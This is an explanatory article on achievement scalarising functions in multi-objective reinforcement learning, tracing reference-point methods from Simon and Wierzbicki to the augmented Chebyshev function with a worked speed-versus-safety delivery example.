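# Achievement scalarising functions in multi-objective reinforcement learning

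## Background: agents with several objectives and the limits of weighted sums

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several objectives at once, such as delivering parcels both quickly and safely. This gives one result per objective, but a learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise. An achievement scalarising function produces that number by comparing the results with requested levels. The main alternative, the weighted sum, multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. It is simpler and far more common, but much of the case for achievement functions rests on its limitations.

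Ordinary reinforcement learning has one objective. An agent (software that steers a robot, for example) repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward as it moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because of chance, the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) therefore rates a policy, as is usual, by its average discounted total, called the return. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest return.

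Most real tasks have several objectives. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want electricity, enough water for irrigation and no floods. Engineers commonly combine such aims into one reward by hand, with a bonus for power, a penalty when farmers lack water and a very large penalty for a flood. They train the agent, check its behaviour, adjust the numbers and train again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is half-blind, so engineers may settle for a policy far worse than one they never tried. Engineers must also guess the preferences of others, such as a government.

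They back this up with two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly while losing little torque. The first used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of the resulting policies were better than those from the first.

The multi-objective version of the problem keeps the rewards apart. At every step the agent receives a list of numbers, one per objective. Discounting and adding up each entry separately, then averaging over chance, gives the policy's return vector:

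R(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy and each r is the list of rewards from one step.

### Comparing return vectors

In an invented example, a delivery agent earns points for speed and for safety, and higher is better on both. It can choose from five policies with these (speed, safety) return vectors: A (10, 1), B (6, 4), C (4, 6), D (1, 10) and E (6, 3). Under A, the agent drives fast and carelessly. Under D, it drives slowly and very carefully, and the other policies fall in between.

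One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because the two are equally fast and B is safer. Neither A nor D dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. Here, A, B, C and D are Pareto optimal, and their return vectors make up the Pareto front. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the front is the right set to keep if all we know about the user is that more is better on every objective. In this example, it narrows the choice from five policies to four but doesn't determine which of the four to use.

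Under a looser standard, a policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on every objective. E is weakly Pareto optimal because the only faster policy, A, is less safe, and B is safer but only equally fast. Even so, nobody who wants both speed and safety has a reason to prefer E to B.

Some scoring rules guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, so an algorithm that maximises one of them can return E. Weak and full Pareto optimality can differ when options tie on an objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one option worth (0.8, 0.2) and another worth (0.8, 0.7). It also proves that the two standards coincide whenever every policy that is not Pareto optimal is beaten on all objectives by one that is, a condition that E violates.

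The ideal point and the nadir point describe how far the front extends. The ideal point combines the best value of each objective on the front, and the nadir point combines the worst. In the example they are (10, 10) and (1, 1). No policy reaches the ideal point, as is normal when objectives conflict. The nadir point depends only on the front, so adding a dominated sixth policy with values (0, 0) would not move it.

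That restriction makes the nadir point hard to find. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, point out that optimising each objective separately gives the ideal point, but that this method does not work for the nadir point when there are three or more objectives. It works with two objectives, such as speed and safety, because the fastest policy on the front is also the least safe, and the safest is the slowest.

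### What weighted sums can and cannot find

The most popular way to pick a single policy is the weighted sum. Someone chooses weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted total. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the score is

score = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for the popularity of weighted sums: an engineer can combine the rewards beforehand and then run any standard single-objective algorithm. Discounting, adding and averaging are linear operations, so weighting the rewards at each step and then totalling them gives the same result as totalling them first and then weighting. As long as all objectives share the same environment, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

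Grand-Clément proves that if every weight is positive, any policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal. For example, suppose policy A is unavailable and all the weight is on speed. B and E then tie at 6, so the agent may choose E even though B dominates it.

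The converse fails in the example. At least one Pareto optimal policy does not score highest under any choice of weights, so a user could not find all the Pareto optimal policies by trying more weights.

| Policy | Speed, safety | Weighted sum | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 1 + 9w | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| B | 6, 4 | 4 + 2w | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| C | 4, 6 | 6 − 2w | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
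| D | 1, 10 | 10 − 9w | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| E | 6, 3 | 3 + 3w | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

To win, B has to beat both A and D. It beats A only if 4 + 2w is greater than 1 + 9w, so w must be below 3/7 (about 0.43), and it beats D only if 4 + 2w is greater than 10 − 9w, so w must be above 6/11 (about 0.55). No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never wins. C never wins either, because it beats A only if w is below 5/11 (about 0.45) and beats D only if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57). D wins when w is below one half and A wins when it is above. At exactly one half they tie, still ahead of B and C.

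Someone who judges a delivery service by whichever objective it does worse on would score A and D at 1 and B and C at 4. This person would prefer B and C, which no weights can select.

The weights also give poor control over the agent's behaviour. Changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the agent from the slowest policy to the most dangerous one, while changing it from 0.51 to 1 has no effect. Hayes and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem in practice, where doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's average power output.

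### Why the front's shape matters

The reason is visible in a plot with speed on the horizontal axis, safety on the vertical axis and the five policies as points. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line away from the origin until it touches only the last point or points. Speed and safety add up to 11 for A and D but only 10 for B and C, so B and C lie behind the line through A and D. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes B and C before it has passed both A and D. No weighted sum can therefore select B or C, which lie where the front bends inwards between its ends.

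A weighted sum can pick a balanced policy, but only if it lies on the outer edge of the convex hull, the shape that a taut string would make around all the points. Qiu and colleagues give an example with four options, three of which are Pareto optimal, namely (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3). The balanced option, (0.5, 0.5), has the highest weighted sum under some weights, but (0.65, 0.3) never does, although it lies between the other two on the front. Its values add up to 0.95, while those of each of the other two add up to 1, so even a shallow dent in the front can prevent weighted sums from ever selecting an option. Researchers have known this for a long time; *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions it only "for the sake of completeness".

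Emmerich and Deutz give an example in which the whole Pareto front curves inward. A farmer wants to enclose as much land as possible in a rectangle while using as little fence as possible. Every square is Pareto optimal, because no other rectangle encloses the same area with less fence. If area and fence are weighted equally, with fence counted negatively, a square with sides of length s scores s²/2 − 2s. This score falls until s reaches 2 and then rises without limit, so the weighted problem has no best solution. A method that looks for a point where the slope of the score is zero would stop at the two-by-two square, which has the lowest score of any square.

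Such failures cannot occur when the set of attainable return vectors is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. Grand-Clément proves that every weakly Pareto optimal policy then maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The proof runs the sliding-line argument in reverse. The vectors that improve on such a policy in every objective form a convex region, and none of them is attainable. Because this region and the attainable set are both convex and do not overlap, a flat boundary fits between them, and its tilt gives the weights.

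Five separate policies are not a convex set unless the agent may randomise among them. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that randomising can produce return vectors that no deterministic policy attains. Whether weighted sums are good enough therefore depends on which policies the agent may use, and in practice that set is often not convex. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted policies that treat groups alike, lead to similar outcomes for them and still earn a high reward. They decided against weighted sums because many common ways of representing a policy give a non-convex set, for which weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal solutions.

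*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same weakness in experiments with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Across 11 different weight settings, linear scoring failed to find solutions in the inward-bending parts of the front. More settings might have filled gaps elsewhere on the front, but none would have found the solutions in those parts.

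### Asking for levels instead

Choosing weights means deciding how much safety to give up for a unit of speed. Many people find it easier to state the outcome they want. The operator of the delivery agent could ask for a speed of at least 5 and a safety of at least 4, which only B provides. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* includes a simple rule of this kind, which discards actions that miss a required level on the first objective and then picks the fastest of the rest.

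A usable method must also handle demanded levels that no policy can reach, and levels so modest that several policies exceed them. In both cases, it should avoid settling for a policy like E. In 1980, Andrzej Wierzbicki's decision theory set out scoring rules for this purpose.

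## 1955 to 1980: from targets to achievement functions

Requested levels entered decision theory in the 1950s, during a dispute about how people choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people simplify their choices to fit a limited capacity for calculation, rather than comparing all the options and taking the best one, as economists usually assumed a rational person would. They can do this by setting an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as very satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon later called settling for a satisfactory result satisficing, in contrast to optimising.

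Simon anticipated the objection that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Part of the answer is that aspiration levels adapt. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, summarises the theory as saying that people who reach their levels easily may learn to raise them, but usually for the next decision rather than the current one. The seller therefore takes the $16,000 in this sale.

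Also in 1955, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson used targets in a calculation about executive pay. Their method became known as goal programming. The user sets a target for each objective, and an optimiser looks for the option that deviates least from the targets. Some versions minimise a weighted sum of the deviations, some minimise the largest deviation, and others handle the objectives in strict order of priority.

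### Why closeness to a target is not enough

Suppose the operator of the delivery agent asks for a speed of 3 and a safety of 3. Policy A (10, 1) falls two points short on safety, and D (1, 10) falls two points short on speed. B (6, 4), C (4, 6) and E (6, 3) meet both targets. A method that only minimises shortfall gives all three the same score, so it may return E, even though B dominates it.

Counting deviations in both directions makes matters worse. E is now the closest policy, 3 units from the target, because it exceeds the speed target by 3 and meets the safety target exactly. B and C are each √10, or about 3.16, units away. B is farther away than E because its extra point of safety counts as a deviation.

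As an outcome improves, its distance from the target shrinks until the outcome reaches the target, then grows again. To guarantee Pareto optimality, a score must keep improving as the outcome improves, and Wierzbicki points out that no ordinary distance does this on both sides of the target.

Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, showed how easily goal programming can return dominated solutions. The test problem had two costs to minimise and a constraint that prevented both from reaching their minimum together. Ogryczak tried eight targets with two versions of goal programming, one minimising the sum of the deviations and the other the largest deviation. Each unit above a cost target carried a penalty of 1 and each unit below it a penalty of 0.9. Both versions returned dominated solutions for three of the eight targets. Given a target of (5, 5), they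 returned costs of exactly (5, 5), although costs of about (4.3, 4.3) were possible. When the costs had to be whole numbers, minimising the sum failed for four targets and minimising the largest deviation failed for six. In some of these cases a Pareto optimal solution scored equally well, but the software happened to return the dominated one.

Ogryczak argues that bad targets don't excuse goal programming, because in a complicated real problem nobody can tell a good target from a bad one in advance. Ogryczak's small remedy was to change the sign of the 0.9, so that a cost below its target counted as a gain, and to break ties by the total. With these changes, all sixteen results were Pareto optimal.

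Other researchers avoided the problem by choosing an unattainable target. In utopia-point methods, the target is the ideal point, (10, 10) in the delivery example, and the optimiser looks for the outcome nearest to it. B and C are about 7.2 units away, E is about 8.1, and A and D are 9. The method thus finds the balanced policies that no weighted sum can select. But the operator cannot influence the result, because the ideal point does not depend on the operator's preferences. Milan Zeleny's displaced ideal, from 1976, lets the user choose a target as long as it lies far enough beyond everything attainable. Wierzbicki objects that setting goals loses its appeal if only unrealistic goals are allowed.

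Even together, these methods did not cover every target. No policy offers both levels of the target (7, 8), but it is not a utopia point either, because A is faster than 7 and D is safer than 8. In a 1979 working paper, *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki noted that the known approaches could not use the information in such a target, and looked for a score that would work with any target.

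### The boss and the staff

Wierzbicki was working at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, which built models for economic and environmental planning. Such a model allows infinitely many plans, so a planner's main difficulty is finding a few worth examining. The standard theory of the time assumed that the planner had a utility function, a formula that ranks every possible combination of results. Wierzbicki doubted that people think this way and gave the example of a parent who goes to the shop for milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for a child, and may add a toy or a garden tool if there is money left. The parent has goals and tries to improve on them once they are within reach, without ranking every possible basket.

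In 1980, Wierzbicki's *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* turned this into a model of an organisation with two members. The boss states an aspiration level for each objective, and together these levels form the reference point. The staff work out which actions are possible and propose one or more detailed plans. The boss accepts a plan or changes the levels, in which case the staff start again.

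The model rests on four assumptions:

1. The boss and the staff have the same objectives in mind and agree on what counts as an improvement in each. They may still disagree about which objectives matter most. The boss sets a level for every objective, and it can help to treat resources such as money and time as objectives too.
2. The boss is consistent, and so never prefers a plan that is worse on one objective and equal on the rest.
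3. The staff are dedicated and efficient. They too prefer improvements, and they propose only Pareto optimal plans.
4. The staff take the requested levels seriously and try to reach them.

Under the last assumption, what the staff must do depends on the levels the boss asks for. If the boss asks for (3, 3), the staff can exceed the request and may decide how by their own preferences. B gives most of the surplus to speed, and C gives most of it to safety. The boss doesn't want to be consulted about this, but the staff may use their own preferences only for the surplus. If the boss asks for (7, 8), the staff must come as close as they can, and they decide what "close" means. If the boss asks for (4, 6), which C provides exactly and no policy improves on, the staff must propose C. They may add alternatives, but they may not replace C with a policy they like better.

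In this last case, the boss controls the organisation, because the boss can get any outcome on the Pareto front by asking for it, whatever the staff prefer.

Wierzbicki acknowledged that real staff bargain with their bosses and that real bosses contradict themselves. A more serious objection is that people satisfice because they have no time to optimise, so an efficient staff seems out of place in a theory of satisficing. Wierzbicki answered that efficiency can be judged relative to the time available, and that the staff only have to avoid plans with obvious room for improvement. Finding the best plan for the organisation as a whole remains the boss's task.

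The 1998 survey calls the resulting behaviour quasi-satisficing: the staff keeps looking for something better after reaching the requested levels, whereas a satisficing staff would stop there. Wierzbicki remarks that only a computer program could behave so well all the time. In the working paper, the boss already stands for the user of a planning model, and the staff for the model combined with an optimiser. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm takes the place of the staff, though a trained agent may not leave its user as much control.

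### Three requirements for the score

To express the staff's preferences as a formula, let R be a return vector and z the reference point. Then R − z lists the surplus on each objective, with shortfalls as negative numbers. An achievement function turns this list into a single score, s(R − z). Wierzbicki set three requirements for this function.

The score must preserve the order of Pareto dominance between return vectors. The weaker form of this requirement is that the score rises whenever every objective improves. The stronger form is that it rises whenever at least one objective improves and none gets worse.

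The score must also identify the target region, which contains every return vector that reaches all the requested levels. An order-representing function gives these vectors a score of zero or higher and all others a negative score. With an order-approximating function, the region scoring zero or higher is slightly larger than the target region. No function can have both an exact boundary and the stronger form of order preservation, so a designer must choose between them.

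Finally, maximising the score must share out the surplus if the levels are attainable, and bring the outcome as close to them as possible if they are not. This requirement is more a description than an axiom, and it follows in part from the other two.

Ordinary utility functions preserve the order of dominance as well. It is the fixed meaning of zero that sets achievement functions apart.

The simplest example is the smallest surplus:

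s = the smaller of (speed − requested speed) and (safety − requested safety)

The score is negative as soon as the policy misses one level. For the three requests discussed above, the five policies score as follows.

| Policy | Speed, safety | Request (3, 3) | Request (4, 6) | Request (7, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| B | 6, 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| C | 4, 6 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 1, 10 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
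| E | 6, 3 | 0 | −3 | −5 |

For the request (3, 3), which led goal programming to E, B and C now tie for first place and E comes behind them.

The staff could use other formulas. One family of formulas in the working paper also describes a consumer with a subsistence level. Above that level the consumer maximises utility, and below it the score is a penalty proportional to the distance from meeting all basic needs. For the delivery agent, the score above the requested levels could be the product of the two surpluses. B and C would then tie at 3 for the request (3, 3). Staff who care more about speed could square the speed surplus before multiplying, which would give B 9 and C 3. For the request (4, 6), C ranks first under either formula, because it scores 0 and all the other policies miss a level and score below 0.

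### What the requirements guarantee

The working paper derives two lemmas and a corollary that make the boss's control precise.

The policy with the highest score is Pareto optimal if the function preserves order in the stronger form, and at least weakly Pareto optimal if it does so only in the weaker form (Lemma 1). To prove the stronger version, suppose that some available policy dominated the one with the highest score. Order preservation would give the dominating policy a higher score, a contradiction. The proof of the weaker version is the same, except that it supposes a policy that is better than the highest-scoring one on every objective.

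This result was already well known, and it also holds for weighted sums with positive weights. It rules out bad policies but doesn't show that the user can get all the good ones.

Lemma 2 fills that gap. Suppose the function is order-representing and the reference point is itself the return vector of a Pareto optimal policy. Then that policy has the highest score, and its score is zero. The proof takes three steps:

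1. At the reference point, every surplus is zero, and so is the score.
2. If another return vector scored above zero, it would have to lie in the target region, because all vectors outside it have negative scores. It would therefore be at least as good as the reference point on every objective.
3. Since it has a different score, it is a different vector, so it must be better on at least one objective. It would then dominate the reference point, which is impossible because the reference point is Pareto optimal.

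The lemma also holds if the reference point is only weakly Pareto optimal, provided the score is continuous. If a vector exactly meets the reference level on one objective, vectors arbitrarily close to it fall short of that level and score below zero, so by continuity its own score cannot be positive. A vector with a positive score must therefore exceed the reference level on every objective, which no policy can do when the reference point is weakly Pareto optimal. A version of the lemma for order-approximating functions covers slightly fewer outcomes.

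The request (4, 6) in the table checks Lemma 2, because it places the reference point at C. C scores 0 and every other policy scores below 0. No choice of weights could have selected C.

The proof holds for a front of any shape. Lemma 2 uses a corner where the weighted sum uses a straight line. For two objectives, the corner is at the reference point, and the target region is the quarter of the plane above and to the right of it. When the reference point lies on the front, the only attainable outcomes in this region are the reference point itself and any that tie with it. This method can therefore find outcomes in a dent in the front that a weighted sum would miss.

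Corollary 2 follows directly from Lemma 2. It states that the boss can obtain any Pareto optimal outcome by moving only the reference point, which the boss places on the desired outcome. If several outcomes tie for the highest score, the corollary selects the one closest to the reference point. The boss can reach the same outcomes whatever the staff's other preferences are.

One limit to this control is that, with an order-representing function, it extends to weakly Pareto optimal outcomes, including some that nobody should want. If the boss asks for (6, 3), B and E both have a smallest surplus of 0, and the tie-breaking rule selects E because it matches the request exactly, even though an efficient staff would never propose it.

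The other, practical limit is that the boss can be certain of getting C only by asking for (4, 6), and a boss who already knew that (4, 6) was on the front would have little need for a staff. Most requests will lie off the front, where the staff's preferences do affect the choice. For the request (7, 8), scoring by the smallest surplus selects C. If the staff measure safety in units twice as large, every safety surplus is halved. B then scores −2 and C scores −3, so the same request selects B.

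Critics had claimed that choosing such scales amounts to choosing weights. Wierzbicki rejected this, arguing that every measurement needs a reasonable scale and that a scale doesn't fix the trade-offs. The delivery example partly supports both sides. For the request (7, 8), the scale determined whether the result was B or C, as a weight might have done. But unlike a weight, the scale doesn't make any outcome unreachable. The request (4, 6), for example, leads to C with either scale.

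### Reading the sign of the best score

Because zero has a fixed meaning, the highest score shows whether a request is realistic. With an order-representing function there are three possibilities:

- If the highest score is negative, no policy reaches all the levels. For (7, 8) it is −3.
- If it is zero, the levels are attainable, but no policy exceeds them all. For (4, 6) it is 0.
- If it is positive, some policy exceeds every level. For (3, 3) it is 1.

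When the score is the smallest surplus, its size also shows how far the request is from being achievable. If the highest score is −3, the operator would have to lower both requests by 3 points, to (4, 5), before any policy could meet them. The highest weighted sum doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the request.

The test applies directly only to the model. Wierzbicki warned that a decision that looks dominated in a model may be sensible, because the decision-maker may have political or aesthetic aims that the model omits, or may know the real constraints better than the modeller.

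### Finding a good request step by step

Since users don't know where the front lies, Wierzbicki proposed that they explore it interactively. The program first maximises each objective separately to show the user roughly what is possible. The user then states a reference point, and the program returns the outcome with the highest score, the decisions that lead to it, and the weights that describe the trade-offs around it.

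The program also reports one more outcome for each objective. It first measures the distance d between the request and the outcome it has just found. Then, for each objective, it raises the requested level of that objective by d, leaves the others at their original levels and maximises the score again.

In the delivery example, the request (7, 8) leads to C (4, 6), which is about 3.6 units away. Raising the speed request by that distance gives (10.6, 8), which leads to B. Raising the safety request by the same distance gives (7, 11.6), which leads to C again. The operator therefore sees both balanced policies after a single request. On a front with many policies, the alternatives are spread widely enough to give an overview when the request is far from the front, and differ only in detail when it is close. The user picks one of the alternatives or states a new reference point, and the cycle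 repeats.

An earlier version of the procedure, in the 1979 paper, restricted how the user could change the reference point. Each new point had to cover at least a fixed share of the distance to the front and stay within a region set by the previous answers. Wierzbicki proved that the gap between reference point and outcome then shrinks to zero, provided the set of attainable outcomes is convex. The proof doesn't cover fronts that bend inwards, for which reference points are most useful. It also doesn't show that the final outcome is the best one for the user.

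Wierzbicki didn't consider this a serious loss and expected users to settle on an alternative well before convergence became an issue. *Reference Point Approaches and Objective Ranking* (Wierzbicki, 2007) also argues on principle that a program that fully estimates its user's preferences ends up making the decision itself. Users learn what is possible by setting reference points, and they are entitled to change their minds as they learn, even if this makes them inconsistent.

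### A trial on Finnish forestry

Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, tried the approach on a model of Finland's forests and wood industry. Much of the conflict in the model was over the price of raw wood, since a higher price raises forestry income and lowers industrial profit. The model covered ten periods, and income and profit in each period were separate objectives, making twenty in all. A reference point therefore consisted of two desired paths over time, one for forestry income and one for industrial profit.

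The score was either the sum of all the surpluses or the smallest surplus multiplied by a coefficient ρ, whichever was lower. With twenty objectives and ρ = 20, the multiplied surplus is never higher than the sum, so only the smallest surplus affects the score. A larger ρ gives the sum more influence.

With a reference point of zero and ρ = 20, every objective had the same surplus, 2.7. At ρ = 100, the guaranteed minimum fell to 1.2. Even at ρ = 25, forestry income rose sharply in the last period, because a large surplus in one period can raise the sum as much as small surpluses in many. Kallio and colleagues concluded that ρ should equal or slightly exceed the number of objectives.

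They then ran eight different pairs of reference paths with ρ = 20. In most cases the resulting paths had the same shape as the reference paths but were shifted up or down. In a separate run with unattainable reference paths, every objective fell 0.8 short except industrial profit in the first period, which did slightly better. A planner could thus shape the outcome over time without stating any trade-offs. The trial showed that the calculations work on a model with hundreds of equations, but the researchers made up the reference paths themselves, so it didn't test whether officials or forest owners would find the method useful.

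In a few runs the paths had large, unexplained spikes. The researchers suspected that several very different solutions tied for the highest score, because maximising the smallest surplus guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. The early periods could determine the score and leave the later ones almost unconstrained. The researchers expected the spikes to disappear once they added a small multiple of each surplus to the score.

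## 1980 to 2010: order-representing and order-approximating functions

Kallio and colleagues hoped to remove the spikes from their forestry paths by adding a small multiple of each surplus to the score. The extra term prevents dominated outcomes from getting the best score, but it also turns an order-representing function into an order-approximating one, which makes the meaning of a zero score less exact.

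### Two properties, two classes

A function that preserves order in the weaker form is called strictly monotone, and one that preserves it in the stronger form is called strongly monotone. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1). A strictly monotone function may give both the same score, but a strongly monotone function must score (1, 2) higher.

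Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, combine this property with a second one, the sign of the score, in two exact definitions:

- An order-representing function is continuous and strictly monotone, and its score is above zero exactly where every surplus is positive. Because of continuity, the score is zero along the edge of the target region. Everywhere outside the region it is negative.
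- An order-approximating function is continuous and strongly monotone. The set where it scores zero or more lies between two widened versions of the target region, one barely wider than the original and the other a little wider still.

"Widened" has an exact meaning. A return vector R belongs to the widened region if

distance from R to the target region ≤ ε × distance from R to the reference point

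where ε is a small positive number. At the reference point itself there is no tolerance, and it grows with distance. With ε = 0.05, a policy 20 units from the reference point may lie up to 1 unit outside the target region. For two objectives, this widening swings each of the region's two edges outwards by about three degrees.

Röpke and colleagues, whose algorithm uses achievement functions to map a Pareto front, define order-approximating functions more loosely. Their definition requires strong monotonicity, but the functions "may assign non-negative values to solutions outside the target region", with no limit on how far outside those solutions can be.

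Taken literally, this wording admits the sum of the surpluses, which is an equally weighted sum with a constant subtracted. If the operator of the delivery agent asks for (4, 6), the sum gives C a score of 0 and both A and D a score of 1, so the operator cannot get C by asking for it. The 1988 definition excludes the sum. A policy that is one unit ahead on speed and one unit short on safety has a sum of zero, yet it lies 1 unit outside the target region and only about 1.4 units from the reference point. Admitting this policy would require an ε of about 0.7, which is not small. The loose wording causes no problem in *Divide and Conquer*, because the function used there also meets the stricter definition.

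### Why a continuous score cannot have both properties

A designer would like a strongly monotone function that scores zero or more on the target region and nowhere else. It would never return a dominated policy, and its sign would show exactly whether a policy meets the request. No continuous function can do this. Suppose one could, and the operator asks for (5, 2):

1. The return vector (5, 2) meets both levels, so it scores at least zero.
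2. The vector (6, 2) dominates (5, 2), so by strong monotonicity it scores more than zero.
3. By continuity, every vector close enough to (6, 2) also scores more than zero. Some of these vectors have a safety just below 2 and so lie outside the target region, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any reference point and for two or more objectives. It needs only a point on the region's edge that exceeds the reference point on one objective. Order-representing functions avoid the contradiction because they are not strongly monotone. They assign zero to every point along the edge, however far it exceeds the reference point. The drawback is that dominated policies can tie for the highest score.

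Lewandowski and Wierzbicki prove a more general result for any continuous score with adjustable parameters, such as weights or reference levels. If, for attainable sets of any shape, a user can reach every Pareto optimal outcome by adjusting the parameters and every outcome with the highest score is at least weakly Pareto optimal, then for some of these sets a dominated outcome ties for the highest score. To avoid this, one must add hard constraints, test whether the highest-scoring outcome is unique, or maximise several times in a row. They are wary of all three. A small numerical error can rule out the only outcome that satisfies a hard constraint, general tests of uniqueness are unreliable, and repeated maximisation takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

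### A score with a jump

The proof depends on continuity. Without it, a function can have both properties. Let u₁ and u₂ be the surpluses on speed and safety, and define

s = u₁ + u₂ if neither surplus is negative

s = −exp(−(u₁ + u₂)) otherwise

The score is zero or higher inside the target region and negative outside it. It is also strongly monotone. Any improvement raises the sum, which increases the score inside the region and brings the negative score closer to zero outside it. An improvement that moves a policy into the region changes its score from negative to non-negative, and no improvement can move a policy out.

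For the request (5, 2), B scores 3 and E scores 2, while A, C and D each fall short of a requested level and score slightly below zero. For the request (4, 6), C scores 0 and the others score below zero. The function therefore ranks B above E for the first request, and the operator can still obtain C by making the second.

Wierzbicki wrote in 1980 that it was easy to show that a function cannot have both strong monotonicity and an exact boundary, but gave no proof and did not limit the claim to continuous functions. As stated, the claim is false. The only continuity condition in that paper appears later, in a corollary about whether Pareto optimal outcomes exist, and the function with the jump satisfies it. Röpke and colleagues repeat the claim without mentioning continuity. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki do mention it, writing that an order-representing function cannot be strongly monotone because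 it would then not be continuous.

So a designer doesn't logically have to choose between the classes, but there are practical reasons to avoid the jump. With the request (5, 2), the vector (6, 2) scores 1 but (6, 1.999) scores about −0.37, so a tiny error in estimating a policy's safety can reverse a ranking.

Another weakness of this particular function is that it ranks all policies outside the target region by the plain sum. For the unattainable request (7, 8), it ranks the two extreme policies, A and D, joint first, although B and C come closer to meeting both levels.

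### The augmented Chebyshev function

Most applications accept a slightly blurred boundary instead. The standard choice is the augmented Chebyshev function:

s = smallest surplus + ρ × (sum of all surpluses)

The name comes from the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference between two points on any coordinate. The small number ρ is fixed in advance. If ρ is zero, only the smallest surplus counts and the function is order-representing. If ρ is positive, the function is strongly monotone, because any improvement raises the sum and cannot lower the smallest surplus.

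For the request (5, 2), the five delivery policies score as follows.

| Policy | Speed, safety | Surpluses | Sum | Score at ρ = 0 | Score at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 5, −1 | 4 | −1 | −0.80 |
| B | 6, 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |
| C | 4, 6 | −1, 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.85 |
| D | 1, 10 | −4, 8 | 4 | −4 | −3.80 |
| E | 6, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.10 |

At ρ = 0, B and E tie at 1, so an optimiser may return E. A small positive ρ breaks the tie in favour of B, which wins for every ρ between 0 and 2. Above 2, A's larger sum outweighs its missed safety level.

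Wierzbicki warned in 1998 that such ties are common in practice, particularly in linear models and in problems with a limited set of options. One Matlab toolbox had maximised the smallest surplus without telling users that the result might be dominated.

An extremely small ρ is not a safe default, though, because B's lead over E in this example is exactly ρ. If ρ is 0.001 and a learning algorithm's estimates are off by more than that, the algorithm may still return E.

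Someone who prefers to keep ρ at zero can detect a dominated result with a second run, as Lewandowski and Wierzbicki suggest. The second run uses the outcome of the first as its reference point, with a small positive ρ. If it returns the same policy, no available policy dominates that policy. Suppose the first run, with reference point (5, 2), returned E. With the reference point at (6, 3) and ρ = 0.05, E scores 0 and B scores 0.05, so the second run replaces E with B.

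### When a missed target wins

The added sum can also override a target. Suppose the operator asks for (5, 3.95), and a new policy F becomes available with a speed of 16 and a safety of 3.9. B meets both levels, while F misses the safety level by 0.05. At ρ = 0.05 their scores are

B: 0.05 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.05) = 0.1025

F: −0.05 + 0.05 × (11 − 0.05) = 0.4975

F has the highest score by a wide margin, although it misses a target and B meets them all. A positive highest score also no longer guarantees that some policy meets the request. Without B, no policy would, but the highest score would still be positive.

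How much speed makes up for a loss of safety follows from the formula. While safety has the smallest surplus, it enters the score twice, once as the smallest surplus and once in the sum. Losing a unit of safety therefore lowers the score by 1 + ρ. Speed enters only through the sum, so gaining a unit of speed raises the score by ρ. The two changes cancel when the agent gains

(1 + ρ)/ρ

units of speed for each unit of safety it loses. At ρ = 0.05 this is 1.05/0.05, or 21 to 1. F offers 10 extra units of speed for 0.1 units of safety, which is 100 to 1, so it beats B easily. B would win only if ρ were below 1/99, where the exchange rate rises above 100 to 1.

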